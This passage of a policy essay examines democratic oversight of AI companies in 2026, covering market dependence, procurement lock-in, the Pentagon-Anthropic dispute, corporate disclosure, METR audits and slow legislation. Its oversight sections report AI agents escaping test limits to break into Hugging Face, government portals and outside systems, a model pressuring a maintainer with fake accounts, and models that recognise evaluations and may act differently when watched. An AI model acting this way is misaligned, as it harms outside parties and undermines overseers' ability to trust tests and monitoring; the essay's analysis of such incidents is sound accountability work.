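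Politicians, however, get credit for growth that voters can see. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and Trump cited the figures on his way to a rally, saying the country was "doing unbelievably well". Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, adds that home building shrank at a 3.3% rate as data centres displaced it. Few people notice the homes that were not built, so a government may feel more dependent on AI investment than Furman's estimate implies.

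The stock market is the most exposed part of the economy. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in household share wealth would cut consumer spending by about 2% of that amount, or $200 billion.

### The fall in technology shares after the midterms

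Two days after the Democrats won the November 2026 midterms, investors seemed to deliver the punishment that Lindblom described. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% and lost roughly $2.5 trillion in value, according to KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*. By Bivens's rule, a lasting loss of that size would reduce spending by at most $50 billion, about 0.15% of GDP.

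Trump blamed the market's fall on the election result. *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (NPR, 2026) likewise attributed it to fear that Democrats would restrict AI. The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from Texas, where the new Democratic governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres. About a quarter of America's planned AI infrastructure is due to go there, according to figures in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Shares in the companies that would suffer most from a moratorium also fell furthest, with an index of chipmakers losing 12.3% in a day.

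| Date | Nasdaq that day | What reporters linked it to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | +1.4% | Relief that the election had settled who controls Congress |
| 5 November | −5.5% | Fear of limits on AI and data centres |
| 6 November | +1.1% | Investors buying AI shares back cheaply |
| 11 November | +1.6% | A further rebound in AI shares |
| 4 December | −2.4% | OpenAI's revenue and a late filing by Nvidia |

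The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because investors already knew the main results on 4 November, when the index rose. Chipmakers were already falling that day, but Amazon, Meta and Google gained because some investors thought limits on building would save those companies money. A day later, traders drew the opposite conclusion from the same election. In between, Qualcomm, a large chip company, had also missed its earnings forecast.

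The S&P 500, a broader index, had recovered nearly all of its loss by 11 November (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). Hinojosa had not backed down in the days after the fall. AI shares then dropped again, and by 20 November the Nasdaq was 17.9% below its 6 October level (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). No election took place in between. Expected limits on data centres probably set off the fall of 5 November, but investors also had other reasons to be nervous about the AI boom. The limits concerned where companies may build, so the fall gives little indication of how investors would react to a law on safety testing.

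Lindblom's mechanism also requires officials to give way, and so far few have. Quasim's *Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion* (2026) reported the day after the fall that Hinojosa still intended to go ahead. On 2 December, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% after members of Congress said they were unconvinced by its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026)). Senators still questioned him the next day about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

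Neither Hinojosa nor the new Congress had taken office by then, and a moratorium may be harder to defend after a year of lost construction. But voters may not blame officials for a slowdown they asked for. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) counts 41 ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, and voters supported a restriction or ban in all but one.

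### What it costs an agency to change supplier

A government depends on AI companies more directly when it is their customer. A programmer can switch models quickly, but a government agency that handles benefit claims must move its records, rebuild the software around the model, get security approval for the new system, retrain its staff, and probably run both systems side by side until it trusts the new one.

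Suppose the agency pays its supplier $10 million a year, a rival offers the same service for $8 million, and switching would cost $12 million. Over a five-year contract, the agency would save $10 million on the service but spend $12 million on switching, so it stays. The current supplier could charge up to $2.4 million a year more than the rival before the agency had a financial reason to leave. It could also miss deadlines or refuse to share test results, as long as the agency minded this less than the cost of switching.

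Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that companies acquire "quasi-governance roles" as their models become part of health care, education and public administration. It adds that Europe regulates digital markets more actively than anyone else but depends on foreign suppliers for most of its AI infrastructure. The essay doesn't identify a case in which a supplier used this position to escape a rule. The agency that buys a model is usually separate from the one that regulates it, so a health ministry's reliance on Google doesn't necessarily stop a competition authority from fining Google. The dependence matters most when a prime minister or president has to choose between the two agencies.

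### Maven and the school in Minab

The American military has already changed the main supplier of one important AI system. Google began working in 2017 on Project Maven, a program to analyse drone video, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the system the military now calls Maven. It combines satellite images, video and other intelligence, marks possible targets and helps officers match them to weapons. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

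The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams had checked these targets around the clock, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target, though planners had probably prepared many of them in advance.

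One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The school stood next to a naval base and had once been part of it. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

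All of these statements could be true, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. An intelligence agency may have kept an old record of the building, Palantir's software may have displayed that record correctly, and an officer may have trusted the display. Without the Pentagon's findings, Congress can't tell which of them should answer for the deaths.

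American courts are unlikely to help either. Federal law bars claims for damages against the government over combat. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), contractors have had a defence against claims of faulty design if they built the equipment to precise specifications approved by the government and warned the government of any dangers they knew about.

Outdated records can lead to deadly strikes even without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had misidentified the building and its databases gave the embassy's old address. The CIA's director explained the mistake to Congress within three months, and the agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others within a year. China could demand an explanation much more forcefully than the families in Minab can, but the Belgrade case still suggests that the Pentagon could account for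 the Minab strike if it chose to, even with several suppliers involved. Congress could also compel officials and company executives to testify.

### The argument from China

Governments also depend on AI companies for military and technological strength relative to other states, which gives the companies' defenders another argument against strict rules. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, Vice President JD Vance said at a 2025 summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In this view, American rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies caught up.

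The argument deserves to be taken seriously because no independent court or free election would constrain a Chinese government with the world's most capable AI, while both still constrain American companies, however imperfectly. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, adds that a country needs a comfortable lead, not just a few weeks, to stop and fix a dangerous model without falling behind. Someone who wants careful development might therefore want the United States to go faster now.

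Much depends on how far a given rule would slow companies down. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a law requires 30 days of outside testing before each release. If researchers carry on with the next model during the tests, each release comes a month later but the delays don't add up. If work on the next model has to wait, a company that releases four models a year loses four months every year, and a rival with no delay would catch up in eighteen months. The argument that rules let rivals catch up is much stronger against a long halt to training than against a duty to report accidents, but its supporters often use it against both.

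China also regulates AI, including through measures on generative AI that, according to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, treat it as a "content intermediary". Those measures are better evidence that China wants to control what models tell people than that it would slow its own research. The White House has also applied the argument unevenly, since it lifted its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They may be right, but if a government can weigh commercial benefits against the risk of helping China, it can also weigh public safety against that risk.

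### When the state coerces the company

Lindblom's prison is hardest to recognise in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In 2025 the company signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. It accepted most military uses of Claude but refused two: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The dispute over those limits moved quickly in 2026:

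- **January:** The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use".
- **24 February:** Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. The Pentagon threatened to force the company to cooperate under a Cold War production law, or to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused.
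- **27 February:** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.
- **26 March:** Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the label. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speech that the constitution protects.
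- **8 April:** A federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version while it considered the case. It thought the harm to one company mattered less than the risk of judges managing military purchases during a war.

The two rulings left Anthropic free to work with civilian agencies but shut out of Pentagon contracts while the cases continued.

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic. It needed months to remove Claude and reportedly used it in Iran the day after Trump's order. But this dependence didn't make officials cautious. They were willing to accept the disruption, and they had other suppliers, so competition among AI companies gave the government more leverage over each of them. Anthropic also survived the punishment and sold shares to the public in November.

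It isn't obvious which side was more democratic. The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto. Anthropic replied that the law hadn't kept up. For example, agencies can buy data about Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine it into a detailed profile of almost anyone. Amodei also said current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own. Neither Hegseth nor Amodei had asked Congress to vote on the limits before the deadline passed.

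If presidents can usually get their way like this, the main danger may be an executive that uses AI companies to escape the constraints on its power. Surveillance that once needed thousands of willing officials would need far fewer, and a president with that power could put even more pressure on the companies. Carvalho's scenario, in which the security state absorbs AI firms altogether, is an extreme version of this danger.

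Remedies for corporate power could make that danger worse. Breaking up a large developer might leave several smaller ones that are easier to intimidate, and a licensing system run by the White House would give a president another way to punish a company that refused an order. Courts, limits on executive power, and public reporting of how agencies use AI would do more good. Congress could also limit surveillance and autonomous weapons by law, and those limits would apply to the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

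## What legislators, regulators and the public cannot see

To write limits like these, members of Congress have to know what AI models can do and how companies and agencies use them. The companies hold most of that knowledge. It can fail to reach the public in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four ways to lose sight of the facts

A company may keep an incident from the government and the public. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later the company published a list of incidents that omitted the Medicare case. Australians found out later that month, when their prime minister revealed it.

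A company may publish its conclusion but keep the evidence private. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 assessed the dangers of using AI to automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", such as internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company and was not convinced by it. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and people answer such questions unreliably. Readers with only the published summary would have found it much harder to reach that judgement.

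Officials can also have the facts and fail to understand them. In 2005, for example, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a memo listing about thirty signs that the investment manager Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. One was that Madoff's stated strategy needed more stock-index options than existed on the exchange, which anyone who knew that market could check. The SEC investigated and found no fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008. The agency's inspector general later reported that the SEC had assigned inexperienced staff, who never confirmed with an outside party that his trades had taken place.

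Finally, officials may understand the facts and keep them from voters, as the Pentagon has done so far with its findings on the school in Minab. In an earlier case, members of the congressional intelligence committees knew that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but secrecy rules stopped them from discussing it publicly. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew the answer, asked the director of national intelligence in a public hearing whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Edward Snowden leaked the programme three months later, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection.

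A duty to report incidents would have exposed the Medicare break-in, but it would not have helped the SEC with Madoff.

### Models that stay inside the company

Thousands of outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but they can't test a model the company uses only internally, which may be its best. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a model it calls only "Model 2". On 15 July, the report's cut-off date, Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and only Anthropic was using it.

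The delay means that public knowledge is always somewhat out of date. Suppose a company uses each model internally for three months before release, and outsiders then need two months to test it and publish their results. Those results describe a model the company has already had for five months. If capability doubles every 12 months, the company's newest model is about a third more capable than the one outsiders have described. If it doubles every six months, the difference is nearly 80%. Faster progress therefore widens the gap between what legislators know and what the company has, even if the company becomes no more secretive.

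Internal models also do risky work, such as writing code and running experiments, and may have access to the company's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safety check that applied only at public release would not have prevented this, because it happened during the test.

METR has tried examining companies on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR assess the AI agents they were using internally during one month. Under the White House pact, companies are to hire outside auditors, but Görgen points out that the auditors' reports go to each company's board, not to any public authority.

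A company's written policies may not fill the gap either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode. One is that Anthropic added to its main safety policy a "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

### What companies publish about the models they release

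Developers also disclose less about their public models than they used to. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no questions, giving one point for each yes. The questions cover topics such as where the training data came from, how much compute the training took and how people use the model. The researchers score what a company has made public, and the company can contest its score before publication.

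In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored 41 on average, down from an average of 58 for 14 companies in May 2024.

| Company | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

Part of the fall comes from changes in the questions and the companies scored, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. IBM scored 95 in 2025, which shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. But IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models, so it has less to lose by answering.

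The index counts disclosures and does not test whether a model is safe. A company could score 100 by describing a dangerous model honestly. The index also covers only models that customers can use, so a company loses no points for disclosing nothing about a model like Model 2.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR has had better access to a frontier AI developer than almost any other outsider. Its two main reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show the extent of that access.

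Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough, a reassurance that weakens as models improve. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

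They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful member of the public would probably have been too optimistic about it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

The November assessment, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to withhold confidential details that might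 help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found some items hard to describe without revealing them.

METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might interpret it differently if they could see it.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by 15 July, and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of the August report describe AI's effect on the speed of research. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's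 central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

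### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full text. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf, saying that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called the decision a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

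Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that keeping something from competitors does not require keeping it from a parliamentary committee.

His argument is strong, because Anthropic's stated reason concerns rival developers and MPs don't train models. The remaining worry is a leak. Parliament also has some power to demand documents. In 2018 another Commons committee compelled an American businessman who was visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents, and then published them. That precedent may make a company more nervous about sharing secrets with MPs, and it does little to help Parliament obtain papers that stay in California. If Anthropic agrees, committee members will learn things they can't tell their constituents, much as Wyden did.

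### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators long-term, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

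Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, whereas a bank supervisor's authority comes from law. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

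The objection about authority seems right. In Bovens's terms, METR can question and judge Anthropic, but the only consequence it can impose is damage to the company's reputation. The objection about independence is less convincing, because METR criticised the company's reports in May, October and November.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who herself works at METR, raises a different worry about relying on auditors. An accountant checks a company's books against standards the profession settled long ago. The science of losing control of AI has no such standards, she writes, and companies don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. An auditor's verdict therefore rests largely on private judgement. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

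### What the developers miss

Even if AI companies published everything they know about their models, the public would not have a complete picture, because the companies don't have one. Developers test how a model behaves by giving it chances to break rules, but this works badly if the model can tell that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

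A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects signs of a test and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it detects such signs in 96% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 0.2% of them. If it detects them in only 10% of ordinary uses, it will misbehave in 4.5% of those uses, more than 20 times as often.

The real difference could be much smaller, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may behave the same way regardless, and may suspect a test just as often in real use. But one limitation listed in Anthropic's August report is that its models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often recognise a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists OpenAI's other checks, which include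 monitoring models during training and internal use. Usually, one AI model monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI found that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

In 2026, testers who deliberately attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for monitoring their internal agents found new vulnerabilities in both. METR's *Updates* describe the two exercises, which each lasted three weeks. One METR employee tested part of Anthropic's system, and another worked with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research to test OpenAI's.

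Companies have also overlooked real incidents. In mid-2026, OpenAI agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC. OpenAI didn't notice; according to Görgen, Transluce, an independent research lab, discovered it. He also cites a New York Times report that months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees warned managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. The managers replied that the tests had to keep to the release schedule.

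In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing files for METR and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as serious.

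A person reading one transcript a minute, full time, would need about 85 years to read those 9.2 million and nearly 4,500 years to read the whole set. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues count the volume of AI decisions as a barrier to oversight, alongside opacity and lack of access. A regulator with every transcript would still need AI to read them, quite possibly a model from the company under investigation.

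### Expertise inside government

The US Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s and produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money, when it had around 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $22 million a year. Some Republicans also thought it was slow and biased. Congress has since replaced part of this capacity, mainly through a science and technology team that the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, set up in 2019. Britain's Parliament still has a similar office, created in 1989.

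Governments struggle to rebuild such expertise because they pay much less than AI companies. The main US federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than seven years of that top salary. Some people accept lower pay to do public work, but a government can't count on finding many of them.

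AISI shows that a government can build substantial capacity to test AI models. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. Its American counterpart received up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, while METR secured around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. AISI can also investigate its own failures. In July it discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. AISI (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real damage, and AISI published an incident report and an analysis of the model's behaviour.

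Technical skill in one institute doesn't automatically reach the rest of the state. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the science committee to the AI minister, asks what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. It also objects to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. AI companies often want to hire the people who understand AI well enough to advise a government.

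### Universities and industry money

Universities could supply independent experts, but most can't afford to train large models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Academics can still study open-weight models, and small labs such as Transluce have made important discoveries, but neither can easily repeat a frontier company's training experiments or examine its internal models.

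Many academics also depend on the industry for money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of the professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

There is better evidence from medicine on what such funding does. A 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, found that drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies. AI research may differ, since anyone can rerun a test on a public model. But a funder can influence a field without changing any results, because researchers tend to study questions for which someone will provide money and chips. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its reviews, but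 it uses access and tokens from several of the companies it studies.

### When is secrecy justified?

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A thief who copied a model's trained parameters could run it without safeguards, and a public list of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help a hacker, or perhaps a model, evade it. Sharing secrets with reviewers also adds some risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic may also be sincere about its reason for the redactions. If the redacted evidence would help rivals speed up, publishing it could make development more dangerous.

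These reasons justify limiting who sees the information more than withholding it from every public body. Governments already let selected legislators see military secrets under strict conditions. The commercial reason is weaker still, because a company's wish to protect its lead doesn't reduce the public's interest in knowing about a serious risk.

Companies have also published findings that hurt them. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, including the one its first search had missed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes other admissions in the August report, such as an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Critics know about these failures mostly because the company described them, so a developer that reports more can look worse than one that reports nothing.

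Voluntary disclosure can still mislead. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials that manufacturers had registered with the US drug regulator against what appeared in medical journals. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published in a journal and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the regulator judged only 51% of all the registered trials positive. Turner's team could discover this only because the regulator had a record of every trial, including the unpublished ones.

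No public body has a record like that for AI incidents inside companies. Outsiders know that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and what it says it found. If another developer has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found no break-ins, found some and kept quiet, or never looked.

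## Why rules arrive late and bind weakly

A law could make companies keep such a record and show it to the state. Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to report their most serious safety incidents, but it defines an incident so narrowly that the break-ins of that summer probably don't count. The rule came after the industry had grown large, and legislators weakened it to get it passed.

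### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why rules for new technologies tend to come late. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are obvious, industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

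He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. Nobody at the time could have confidently predicted how cars would reshape cities, and by the time people understood this, they had rebuilt the cities around cars.

A rough calculation shows when it makes sense for a legislature to delay a safety rule. Suppose the rule costs 10 if the legislature adopts it now and 40 if it waits three years, after companies have built their products without it. Waiting will reveal whether the technology is dangerous enough to need the rule. If the probability that the rule is needed is *p*, waiting costs 40*p* on average, which is less than the cost of acting now when *p* is below 25%.

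But a rule written in ignorance may also fail. If it has an even chance of working, and the legislature must replace a failed rule at the later cost, acting now costs 10 + 20*p*. Waiting then costs less whenever *p* is below 50%. Any harm done during the three years would lower that threshold again.

To keep control possible, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, and watching closely for mistakes. California's law has a similar aim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls the choice between ineffective early rules and dangerous delay an "evidence dilemma", and describes the law as a way to ease it, because the evidence companies must now produce can inform later laws. One member of that report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and another works at the state office that receives the companies' reports.

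### How fast companies and governments move

On 18 November 2026, Google released its fourth AI model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Laws usually take much longer to pass, though some governments have moved quickly.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| US government restricts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after its launch | 3 days |
| Google releases four models | 7 weeks |
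| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months |
| Illinois's SB 315, from passage to the first required audits | 19 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to fines for developers of general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the first of its postponed high-risk duties | 6 years 7 months |

The length of the legislative process explains only part of the delay in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Its "high-risk" duties cover AI used for tasks such as hiring and lending, and most were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The technical standards companies would need were late, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had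 publicly asked for a two-year pause.

The comparison with Google is also a little unfair, because a legislature doesn't need a new law for every model. A duty to report accidents works as well for the fourth model as for the first. The definitions of which models a law covers go out of date faster. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate of how fast training costs fall. If the number of operations needed falls at the same rate, in two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with an eighth of the computing, well below the threshold. An earlier draft let the state's attorney general adjust who was covered. Under the final law, a state department recommends changes once a year, and the legislature has to pass them.

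The executive branch took the fastest action in the table. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, Anthropic effectively had to disable both models for every customer worldwide. Officials reportedly acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, told them how a user could bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

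An executive order that month directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Officials finished this voluntary framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October. Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

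Governments can keep up with AI companies when a few officials act alone. But if the rules are secret, Congress can't tell whether officials apply them equally to a company the president likes and one he has threatened.

### The fight over state laws

Most of the binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states. Congress can override, or "preempt", these rules by passing a federal law. AI companies generally prefer one national set of rules to fifty different ones. But if Congress preempts the state laws without replacing them, the companies will have no specific rules to obey.

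Republicans made the first serious attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, when they attached a ten-year ban on enforcing them to their tax bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, but the opposition was less firm than that margin suggests. Days earlier Marsha Blackburn, a leading Republican critic of the ban, had agreed to a five-year version, and the compromise collapsed only when she changed her mind.

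Supporters then tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. Because a president cannot repeal state laws by decree, the order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

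In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft "Great American AI Act", which would have overridden state AI laws for three years. OpenAI published its own plan the same week. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the plan's central idea, "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. Companies would still get a single set of rules, but the states would in effect have written much of it.

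Neither plan became law. At the end of September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and called consensus "elusive". Duball described Congress as at an impasse in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December the state laws were still standing. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but they will need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to enact a federal law.

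The case for a single set of rules is reasonable, and states accept it when they override local governments. California's SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm also found that the California, New York and Illinois laws share a core template, so a developer that complies with one has already done much of the work of complying with the other two. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is therefore fairly weak for these three, whatever its merits for the many state laws on chatbots and automated decisions.

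### The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities"

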